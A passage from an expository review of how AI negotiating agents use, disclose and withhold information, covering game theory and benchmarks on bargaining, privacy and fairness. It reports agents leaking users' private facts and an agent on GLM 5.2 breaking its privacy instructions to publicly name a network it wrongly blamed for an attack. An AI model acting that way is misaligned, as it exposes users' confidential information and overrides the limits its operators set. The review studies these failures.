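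The share of gains lost to secrecy depends on which values are likely. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no procedure can guarantee a higher fraction in every case. Some gains can therefore go unrealised even when agents bargain well. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites the impossibility result as context for its finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised.

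The result holds only if the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible costs. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 75 and the seller's cost is below 75, both will always accept a fixed price of 75. The ranges in *Used Car Salesbots?* did not overlap either, which may help explain why its agents closed at least 97.5% of their deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that fully efficient trade is possible in some cases.

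### When early news destroys insurance

Disclosure can also prevent a worthwhile agreement. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people 100 and the other nothing. Each person's utility from an amount *x* is √*x*, so an extra unit of money matters less to someone who already has a lot. If they agree before the toss to split the money, each is certain of 50, which has a utility of √50 = 7.07. If someone announces the result first, the winner no longer has a reason to share. Each person's expected utility before the announcement is then

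½√100 + ½√0 = 5.

The announcement is true and free, and both people hear it, yet it lowers each person's expected utility to 5, the same as the utility of a certain payment of 25. Each person would therefore give up as much as 25 of their 50 to keep the result secret until they had made the agreement.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, made this argument with traders who own claims to corn that pay out under different future conditions. He concluded that cautious traders would pay a well-informed outsider to stay silent until they had traded. News that arrives after the traders have insured each other does not do this harm.

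Hirshleifer also showed that information can benefit one trader without benefiting the group. In his numerical example, all traders begin with the same holdings. A trader who secretly learns which conditions will occur can raise its expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, but the gain comes entirely from the other traders. If everyone learns the same thing, expected utility stays at 9.54. Likewise, if a sale would have gone ahead anyway, an agent that works hard to discover the other side's limit may get a better price without creating any value.

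Early news can still be worthwhile if people can use it to produce more. In the coin example, both people could expect to benefit only if the news let the winner turn the 100 into more than 200, since ½√200 = 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own, but it weakens the insurance they can get by trading with each other.

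In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, each side already knows its own price limit, and keeping it secret can prevent a sale. In the coin example, neither person knows the result yet, so both are willing to share the risk. Whether early disclosure helps depends partly on whether the agents still have a risk to share.

### Ten models in three markets

Neither theory predicts how language models will use what they learn, so Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main tests, copies of the same model dealt with each other, and the prompts told every agent to maximise its own gain. The information about other agents was always true, so agents did not have to judge whether to believe it, as they would with cheap talk (messages that do not directly affect payoffs and cannot be checked).

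The tests covered three markets. In the trading market, two agents exchanged units of different resources, and each wanted what the other had most of. In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price for one item. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price without seeing the other prices. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint between their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

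Each market had three levels of disclosure:

| Market | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Own values | Also how the other agent ranks the resources | Also the other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining | Own limit | Also whether a profitable price exists | Both limits |
| Auction | Own limit | Also the order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | All values and costs |

Erdogan and colleagues scored outcomes by total gains in the trade and auction markets, and by the Nash product in bargaining. If *S* is the score of an outcome, *S*₀ the score with no trade and *S*\* the best possible score, then

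realised performance = (*S* − *S*₀) / (*S*\* − *S*₀).

They also measured candidate quality on the same scale. In trade and bargaining, this is the score of the best proposal anyone made that left neither side worse off. In auctions, it is what the pairs would have gained if every profitable pair had traded, whatever prices they named. The realisation gap is candidate quality minus realised performance. A large gap means the agents found good opportunities but did not turn them into good outcomes.

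Some of the main results for realised performance are below, as percentages of the maximum. The bargaining figures come from negotiations of up to six messages.

| Market | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-6 Sol | 71 | 83 |
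| Bargaining | GPT-5.1 | 77 | 57 |
| Bargaining | Grok 4.7 | 71 | 17 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Disclosing exact values can reduce the total gains from a trade. Suppose agent A holds resource X and agent B holds resource Y, and each values a unit of its own resource at 20 and a unit of the other's at 80. If they swap two X for two Y, each gains 120, for a total of 240. If A gives only one X for two Y, A gains 140 and B gains 40, for a total of 180. B still prefers this to no trade. A can tell which way the resources should move from B's ranking alone, but if it knows B's exact values, it can also work out how bad a deal B would accept.

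In one market, a pair of Claude Sonnet 5 agents swapped two units for two when they had only the rankings. With exact values, they agreed on one for two, which gave 75% of the maximum total. On average, however, Sonnet 5 did better with exact values because its proposals improved.

The trade figures fit the distinction between discovery and capture. With rankings alone, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already within 3 points of the maximum, so exact values could help them find little more, while Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna were missing more than a quarter of the possible gains. In markets where B had more opportunity to take a larger share at the expense of the total, exact values raised B's gain among the GPT-6 Sol agents by 11.1% of the maximum total and cut A's by 22.5%. The number of counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Such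 counteroffers do not always make the result worse, since Luna also made more of them with exact values and its total gains still rose.

When agents know both limits, they can agree more often but divide the surplus less evenly. In four-message negotiations between GPT-5.1 agents, full disclosure raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average Nash score of the agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. In the two-message version, the agent that spoke first had a large advantage. With full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded. In the sale with a value of 100 and a cost of 60, those shares would mean prices of about 99 and 60. With coarse disclosure, the sellers' shares were 68.8% and 27.4%.

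Longer conversations reduced the advantage of going first for most models. Under full disclosure, the average score of GPT-6 Sol's agreements was 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception. Even with six messages, its sellers took 98.7% of the surplus when they went first and 17.4% when they went second. With full disclosure, its agents nearly always proposed a balanced price at some point, but they rarely settled on it.

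In the auctions, full disclosure reduced total gains for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, since candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model. The losses came from the prices they named. Suppose a seller with a cost of 60 knows that its likely partner values the item at 100, and asks for 95. The buyer, knowing the seller's cost, bids 65. Both would gain from a sale, but the bid is below the asking price and neither can revise it, so no sale takes place. If these two were the only traders, any price from 60 to 100 would be a Nash equilibrium if both named it, so they can't work out which price to name just from knowing each other's limits.

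These losses were largest where a sale was worth most. In markets where the smallest gain from a worthwhile sale would have been 35 to 50, nine models completed fewer trades with full disclosure than with coarse disclosure. When that gain was only 2 to 8, several models completed more trades with full disclosure.

The pattern was similar when different models bargained with each other. When the surplus was 15 or less, full disclosure improved the average score of all six pairings. When the surplus was more than 35, it lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. The benefit with a small surplus is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. Values and costs in this market ranged from 20 to 100, so even the best procedure for agents that know only their own limits would miss every sale with a surplus below 20. Under coarse disclosure, such agents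 learn that a mutually acceptable price exists but not what it is. In one negotiation between Sonnet 5 agents, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer's value was 41.4. The seller asked for 70 and then 55. The buyer tried to accept 55, at a loss of 13.6, but the software blocked the deal.

### More resources and a mediator

Exact values become more useful when good trades are harder to find. With two resources, agents can maximise the total by swapping everything they have in abundance, and rankings are enough to suggest this swap. With ten resources, the same approach gives only 43–72% of the maximum, because some transfers move a resource to the agent that values it less. The agents cannot identify these transfers from rankings alone, since B may prefer resource 3 to resource 7 and still value both less than A does.

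With ten resources, all ten models made better proposals under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure, and nine achieved higher total gains. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. This test used only six basic markets, each repeated with the resource names swapped. Adding resources also changed how much one side could take at the other's expense, so any effect of adding them may not come only from trades being harder to find.

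Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only their own values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised their total gains by 30.6% of the maximum. With full disclosure, the increase was 2.8%.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the two agents' total gains. It proposed a single trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. For all four models tested, the mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum, whereas agents negotiating directly did better with only the rankings than with exact values. When less information was available, direct negotiation beat the mediator because the agents could learn from each other's messages.

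This result suggests giving exact values to a mediator rather than to the two bargainers. But the mediated version also changed the goal, the prompt and the way the agents communicated, so the change of recipient may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Other features of the experiments limit how well the results apply to system design. Each agent had a known utility function and a clear goal, whereas a real user's preferences may be uncertain or change. The trading prompt encouraged value capture by telling agents to seek their highest personal gain and stating that equal gains were not an objective. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not variation in a model's responses across repeated runs of the same input. All models ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change how they use the information.

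### A marketplace with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining agents with real people and possessions. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents, each with a $100 budget, then traded on the messaging service Slack without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

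All the agents in that marketplace ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The company also ran three simulated versions with the same people and items. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65.

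These price differences are value captured from the other side, but Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which may mean their agents found trades the Haiku agents missed. Anthropic could not measure how much the buyers valued the goods, so the effect on total gains is unknown. It also cautions that Opus agents may have chosen better opportunities, which would exaggerate their price advantage.

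The experiment did not vary disclosure, but some agents revealed their limits. In the version where the bike sold for $65, the buyer's agent had said it could spend up to $100, its entire budget. The seller's agent still asked for only about $75 and then accepted less. One sale is weak evidence, but it resembles the failure to exploit known limits in *Used Car Salesbots?*.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

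People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed marketplace and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in the real marketplace would have had even less information, because someone who sells a bike for $38 does not normally find out that another agent could have sold it for $65.

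## What an agent can credibly say and what it may hold back

In the market tests by Erdogan and colleagues, all the information an agent received about the others was true. Agents acting for different people usually have to rely on each other's messages. If Tom's assistant says three o'clock is very difficult for him, Maya's assistant has to consider that Tom's assistant might say this even if it were false.

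### When words alone are believable

Maya's assistant cannot check a claim like this, which makes it cheap talk. To see how much cheap talk a listener can believe, suppose a team's agent knows what share of a computing cluster its job needs, and a scheduling agent decides how much to allocate. The need *θ* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the allocation is *y*. The scheduler wants to match the need, so its loss is (*y* − *θ*)². The team's agent wants a little more than it needs, so its loss is (*y* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. With *b* = 0.1, an agent that needs 0.5 wants 0.6.

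This agent cannot credibly report an exact number. If the scheduler believed every report, an agent that needed 0.5 would say 0.6. If the scheduler subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the agent would say 0.7. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the true value. With *b* = 0.1 there can be two ranges, "low" for needs below 0.3 and "high" for needs above it. The scheduler allocates the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An agent that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both allocations, so it is indifferent between the messages. Agents that need less prefer to say "low" and agents that need more prefer to say "high", so none of them gains by lying.

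The same reasoning limits the number of messages. At each boundary, the sender's ideal allocation must lie halfway between the two allocations on offer, which makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *w*, the lengths add up to

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* must be positive, *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. The limit is seven messages when *b* = 0.01, three when *b* = 0.05 and two when *b* = 0.1. When *b* is 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, and it conveys no information.

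The closer two agents' interests are, the more precise the messages the receiver can believe. A buyer's agent that cares only about the price always wants the seller to think its limit is lower than it is, so the seller has no reason to believe what it says about that limit. Even agents with similar interests may fail to communicate. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, so the absence of communication is also an equilibrium.

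The sender also loses when the receiver cannot trust it, so it can gain from being unable to lie. With *b* = 0.1, the scheduler's average loss is 0.083 without any message and 0.031 with two possible messages. The team's agent loses 0.01 more in each case, so its loss with two messages is 0.041. If it could commit to reporting the exact truth, it would lose only 0.01.

### When silence gives the answer away

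Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began a different line of theory in 1981. In their models, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a seller's agent has a signed test report that rates its product from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the rating they expect. If all sellers kept their reports private, buyers would pay 50. Every seller with a rating above 50 would then show its report. Buyers would infer that the silent sellers were below 50 and pay them 25, so sellers above 25 would show their reports too. This process, which game theorists call unravelling, continues until only a seller rated 0 has nothing to gain by showing its report.

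Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly. If showing the report costs 10, a seller with a rating of 20 nets 10 by showing it and gets 10 by staying silent, because buyers pay silent sellers their average rating, which is 10. Sellers below 20 therefore stay silent. Unravelling also stops early if buyers can't tell whether a seller has a report. If half the sellers have none, buyers would pay a silent seller about 41, and sellers whose reports show a lower rating would withhold them.

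Drawing on work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, Tian (2026) argues in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* that a capable AI agent can imitate a weaker one, but a weaker agent cannot necessarily fake abilities it lacks. Passing a hard test is therefore good evidence of ability, but failing it is poor evidence of inability if the agent might benefit from seeming weak.

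Unravelling also assumes that at least some senders gain by proving the truth. A buyer that proves its limit may gain almost nothing, whether the limit is high or low, because the seller can then charge nearly that much. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses games like this, where a fully informed receiver would take nearly all the gains. Such games have many equilibria. In some, the sender does as well as if it had committed in advance to the best rule for what to reveal. In others, it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

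When agents can prove what they know, staying silent can also reveal information. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak. If the defender is strong, its AI will prove this, because the proof deters the attack. An attacker that hears nothing can therefore conclude that the defender is weak. The defender could avoid this by committing its AI in advance to reveal nothing. A mere promise of silence would not be credible, because the AI would have reason to break it whenever the defender turned out to be strong.

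### Catching a liar

Agents can often partly check a claim by comparing sources. Anthropic tested whether its Claude models do this unprompted. In each run, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which route to take. It relied on four scripted scouts for facts such as a route's speed. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

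As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the older Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a listener that trusts every report and one that detects the liar perfectly. Newer models came closer to the perfect detector, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios tested.

The test was easier than dealing with a strategic liar, which could report accurately until it had a lot to gain from a lie, or lie only about facts that no other source could see. Anthropic also warns that making agents more sceptical in general would make it harder for groups to solve the hidden-profile tasks, where a group could find the right answer only if it believed facts that a single member knew. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, however, so the results do not show that agents must choose between the two skills.

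A listener can also ask someone else, which helps when valid proof of one claim makes a different claim look better supported than it is. In *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*, Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026) simulated a 2022 attack in which a small hosting company announced that it could carry traffic for a block of Amazon's internet addresses. The announcement had passed the standard automated checks, but these did not establish whether the company had permission to carry Amazon's traffic. An agent built on Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight model, took the checks as sufficient proof and accepted the route. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 refused it. They noticed this gap, and Amazon's agent denied having authorised a record that the company relied on.

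### Disclosure with conditions attached

Sometimes an agent has evidence that would settle a dispute, but revealing it would expose the agent to harm. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 either accepts it or fights. Country 2 could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 would then know where to launch a surprise attack, which it would not risk without an inspection because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong Country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and if Country 1 thinks strength is unlikely, it offers too little and they fight.

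Country 2 could safely disclose its strength if Country 1 first bound itself not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton model this with programs that act for the agents and can respond to each other's code. Each program takes as inputs its owner's private information, the other programs and a shared random signal. It also contains an agreed plan, which gives an action for every combination of private facts, and a punishment for agents that do not follow the plan. It then works in three steps:

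1. The program checks whether the others would disclose their owners' information and follow the plan.
2. If they would, it discloses its own owner's information to them and follows the plan.
3. If one of them would not, it withholds the information from that agent and carries out the punishment.

Each program outputs a set of disclosures and actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect under the punishment. This includes fully efficient trade in cases where Myerson and Satterthwaite proved it impossible. Their theorem requires that each side have a reason to report its limit honestly, but these programs can make a deal conditional on proof, so an agent gains nothing from a false report.

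The first step could go on forever, because each program has to simulate the other, which is simulating it. To prevent this, each program has a small probability *ε* of cooperating without checking, and the shared signal makes all the programs do so at the same point. Cheats can exploit this, but they gain at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the largest possible payoff, which is about 2% of that payoff when *ε* = 0.01.

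The scheme fails if an agent cannot show that the program it shared is the one that controls its behaviour. Sharing the program may also reveal secrets it contains, such as a buyer's limit. Agents from different developers may be unable to interpret each other's commitments, or they may favour different plans. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no AI system was transparent enough to meet their assumptions, and they present the scheme as an ideal. To protect the code, they suggest that copies of the agents could meet in a secure box, where they could read each other's code but not act outside the box. The box would release only the programs' decisions and any disclosures they had agreed to, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

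### Bargaining in a sealed environment

Hardware for something like this box already exists. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program while hiding its data, even from the machine's operator. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one to sell inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea before learning what it is, but may then use it without paying. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. If the inventor keeps it secret for fear of theft, the inventor gets 40 and the investor gets nothing.

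In the proposal, both sides delegate the negotiation to AI agents. The inputs are the invention, which the inventor gives to its agent, and a budget, which the investor gives to the other agent. The process has five steps:

1. Both sides agree to use the sealed environment. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
2. Inside it, the inventor's agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent.
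3. The agents bargain over a price within the budget.
4. Each agent accepts the deal or exits.
5. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes the whole session.

If the agents divide the gain of 60 evenly, the inventor gets a price of 70 and the investor is left with 30. The inventor's agent can safely reveal everything because, if there is no deal, the other agent loses its memory of what it was told, which no human negotiator could promise.

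The main point of failure is the hardware, since attackers sometimes break into such environments. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that at least *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. If the chance of detecting each provider's breach is *p* and the penalty is *C*, theft does not pay as long as the invention is worth no more than

*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

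With a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can protect an invention worth up to *C*, while a scheme that takes three conspirators to break can protect one worth up to 21*C*. If the invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor should reveal only a part worth up to that limit.

The agents may also misjudge the price. The inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low, and the budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay. In one example, where inventions are worth at most 1, an investor still gains on average with pricing errors of up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget cap. But errors in the model are unrelated to an invention's complexity. If agents make larger errors about complex inventions, the gains could be much smaller.

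Agents must also recognise when the environment is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. They varied the evidence of security in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

| Evidence in the prompt | Average disclosure |
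|---|---|
| Statement that the environment is not sealed | 0.30 |
| Statement that it is sealed | 0.45 |
| The same statement, and a security check that passes | 0.47 |
| The same statement, and a security check that fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models disclose less. A passed check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but cut GPT-4o's by 71%. The effect of an unverified statement is more worrying, because a dishonest investor could make the same claim just as easily. The experiment simulated both the environment and the check, and it used disclosure as an indirect measure of what the models believed. Even so, an inventor using one of these models could not count on it to reveal an invention when that was safe, or to keep it secret when the only assurance was the investor's word.

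Bottazzi and Park describe an earlier trial in which agents playing the board game Diplomacy could negotiate in a sealed setting. These agents sent fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents in the ordinary game.

### Information that belongs to the user

An agent may have no right to disclose something, even when the disclosure would be credible and useful. For example, Tom's medical appointment would explain why he needs the morning slot, but Tom may not want his assistant to mention it.

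Agents do not always recognise what is private. In one task from *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025), agents for research teams negotiate over 200 computer chips. One agent, answering a routine question that was not meant to trick it, revealed that its team could manage with fewer chips by working overtime. This weakened the team's position and exposed its staffing problems. When the models had to classify facts as private or shareable, they marked private facts as shareable 35.2% of the time on average, compared with 10.2% for people.

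*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025), a larger version of the test, measures what agents reveal while they negotiate. It contains 200 tasks in which three to seven agents must agree on a plan, such as how to fund and build a renewable energy project. The private facts affect which plans are acceptable, so agents cannot ignore them. The agents had up to ten rounds to message individuals or the whole group, and a plan passed only if everyone accepted it. In one condition, the prompt listed the private facts and the penalty for revealing them. In the other, the agents had to work this out from context.

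| Model | Private facts leaked, no explicit instruction (%) | Private facts leaked, explicit instruction (%) | Tasks ending in agreement, no explicit instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 25.0 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 50.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 13.5 |

Explicit instructions reduced leaks by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most leaks were partial, with the agent hinting at a fact without stating it. With explicit instructions, GPT-5 fully revealed 5% of its private facts and hinted at another 20%. A hint can do as much damage as a full disclosure, but it can also be a reasonable compromise. If the appointment were private, saying that Tom had "a health matter" at three might count as a partial leak, while saying only that the time was very difficult would reveal much less.

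Juneja and colleagues also found that plans tended to meet more of the requirements when agents leaked more, which they interpret as a trade-off between privacy and getting the task done. This is only a correlation, and agents that talk more may both leak more and negotiate better. The differences between models don't fit a strict trade-off either, since GPT-5 leaked the least but its plans generally met the most requirements.

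*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents withhold too much information as well as whether they reveal too much. Its 160 workplace scenarios each involve three to five agents, which can post to the whole group or send private messages. Some facts can be shared with everyone, some only with particular colleagues, and some must be kept secret. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan redundancies, and the personnel officer must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave.

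With a basic prompt, the rate of serious privacy violations ranged from 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1 to 24.3% for Llama 4 Maverick. But DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.54 out of 1 for conveying permitted facts to the right people, and 0.16 for asking for facts it needed. Across all models, 15.5% of conversations with the basic prompt ended without any agent learning anything it needed. Asking was the weakest skill for every model. In about 80% of the cases where an agent failed to make a request it should have made, it asked no one. In the rest, it asked the wrong person or used the wrong channel.

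Better reasoning about the other agents reduced both problems. In one method, a separate call to the same model analysed what each colleague knew and wanted before the agent spoke. This cut GPT-4o's violation rate from 9.2% to 1.9% and raised its score for sharing permitted facts from 0.44 to 0.52. In another, the agent kept running notes on its colleagues, which brought the violation rate to 2.7% and the sharing score to 0.54. When the notes covered only the agent's own plans, the violation rate was 7.1% and the sharing score 0.47. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking about the other agents, not just from taking notes.

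These results may not contradict the trade-off in *MAGPIE*, because the tasks differ. YS and colleagues made sure that agents could get the facts they needed without breaking any privacy rules, so an agent could improve on both measures by sending the right facts to the right people. In *MAGPIE*, the private facts help determine which plan will work. An agent may be able to share a less detailed consequence of those facts, such as the lowest budget its user can accept. If even that would reveal too much, the user has to decide whether an agreement is worth the disclosure.

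Pereira and colleagues observed two responses to such a conflict in another simulation. Requests from a network called EveLink had overloaded a web server at the Association for Computing Machinery, and a student's agent asked why the site was down. The association's agent had instructions to keep certain details private. When it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, it explained that the server was overloaded, withheld the source of the requests and left the repair to an administrator. When it ran on GLM 5.2, it could not change the firewall without permission, so it publicly named EveLink and asked another network for help. EveLink stopped sending the requests, but the agent had broken its privacy instructions. It had also mistaken the requests for an attack, which the student's report blamed on EveLink.

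## How much of its own goal an agent should give up

Some compromises leave nobody worse off. Suppose two research teams share a computer, and their agents have to divide its weekday hours and its weekend hours. Team A values all the weekday hours at 8 and all the weekend hours at 2. Team B values them at 3 and 7. If the agents split both evenly, A gets 4 + 1 = 5 and B gets 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. If A takes every weekday and B takes every weekend, A gets 8 and B gets 7.

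Both teams gain because they care about the two issues in different proportions. For each percentage point of the weekend hours it gives up, A needs at least a quarter of a point of the weekday hours in return. B would give up to 2.3 points, so any rate in between benefits both teams. If both teams valued the weekday hours at 8 and the weekend hours at 2, no such trade would exist. Each agent only has to reveal which hours its team wants more. Conceding half of every issue may look fair, but here the agent's own team would lose 3 points and the other team 2.

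An agreement should also leave each side at least as well off as no agreement would. Being on the Pareto frontier does not guarantee this, since even a policy that ignores one party can be on it, as Critch points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). If team A could rent a machine worth 6 to it, its agent should refuse the even split, which gives A only 5, and accept the trade, which gives A 8. This test gives A's agent a reason to pretend that the rented machine is worth more than 6, since doing so could get it better terms.

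### Rules for dividing the gains

Many agreements usually pass that test, so agents need a way to choose among them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game in which three common rules give three different answers. For example, the agents of two companies might each have to pick a data format. If they pick different formats, neither company gains anything. Format X suits company A much better, and format Y suits both moderately well. The agents can also decide by a coin toss that both can see.

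| Choice | A's gain | B's gain | Total gains | Smaller gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Format Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The maximum-total rule picks X. The equal-gain rule, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible, picks Y. The Nash rule picks the coin toss because it has the largest product of gains.

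The maximum-total rule is better for both companies if they expect to meet often and each is equally likely to be the favoured one, because it gives each an average of 2.5 per meeting, while the equal-gain rule gives each only 2. In a single meeting, B can't count on being favoured later, and the equal-gain rule protects it. Unlike the Nash rule, both rules depend on the units. If someone records B's gains on a scale ten times finer, the maximum-total rule switches to Y and the equal-gain rule switches to X.

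When the gains are in money and one side can pay the other, the rules no longer conflict. The companies can choose X and have A pay B 1.5, which leaves each with 2.5. This outcome has the largest total gain, the largest gain for whichever side gains less, and the largest product of the two gains. Two people who want the same meeting room usually have no comparable way to compensate each other.

Another rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of its best possible payoff. For the data formats, both this rule and the Nash rule select the coin toss, which gives each company 75% of its best outcome. For the shared computer, the Nash rule selects the plain trade, with payoffs of 8 and 7 and a product of 56. But either team would get 10 if it had the computer to itself, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires equal payoffs. Team A therefore hands over one eleventh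 of its weekday hours, and each team gets about 7.3. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses these two rules to illustrate how agents can disagree about fairness even when they all know each other's payoffs.

More argument may not settle which rule is right, because each lacks a property that people find reasonable. Under the Nash rule, one side can end up worse off when the available outcomes improve. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule depends on outcomes that neither side will get, such as having the computer to oneself.

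### When fair-minded agents fail to agree

Suppose company A trained its agent to maximise the total and company B trained its agent to equalise the gains. A's agent picks format X, B's agent picks format Y, and both companies get nothing, even though both agents are well informed and follow rules that treat the companies impartially. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It arises because the payoffs are lopsided. If X gave A 3 and B 2, and Y gave A 2 and B 3, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss.

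One experiment tested how serious the problem is by training simple agents separately and then pairing them. Some of the agents followed a plan that scored highest under a given rule, and punished partners that departed from it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game, where it is obvious what cooperating means, agents that had never met still cooperated. In two lopsided bargaining games, results slipped a little when both agents had learned the same rule and fell sharply when they had learned different ones. In one of these games, agents also punished partners for following a different idea of fairness, as if they had cheated.

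Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable rules instead of one:

1. The agent starts by following one rule from its set.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different rule from the set, the agent picks again at random.
3. It punishes its partner only for behaviour that looks like real defection.

In the repeated data-format game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common. The games were very simple, though, and the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly.

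A flexible agent can lose out to a stubborn one. If it accepts either the maximum-total rule or a rule against inequality, and its partner accepts only the rule against inequality, they will always end up following that one. Each company therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but if both do, neither gains anything. An agent can limit its losses by refusing any outcome that no impartial rule would select. Suppose one option gives the two sides 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second side prefers 1 and 11, but that option has a smaller total, a smaller minimum and a wider gap, so the first side's agent can reasonably reject it.

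### Giving weight to the other side's payoff

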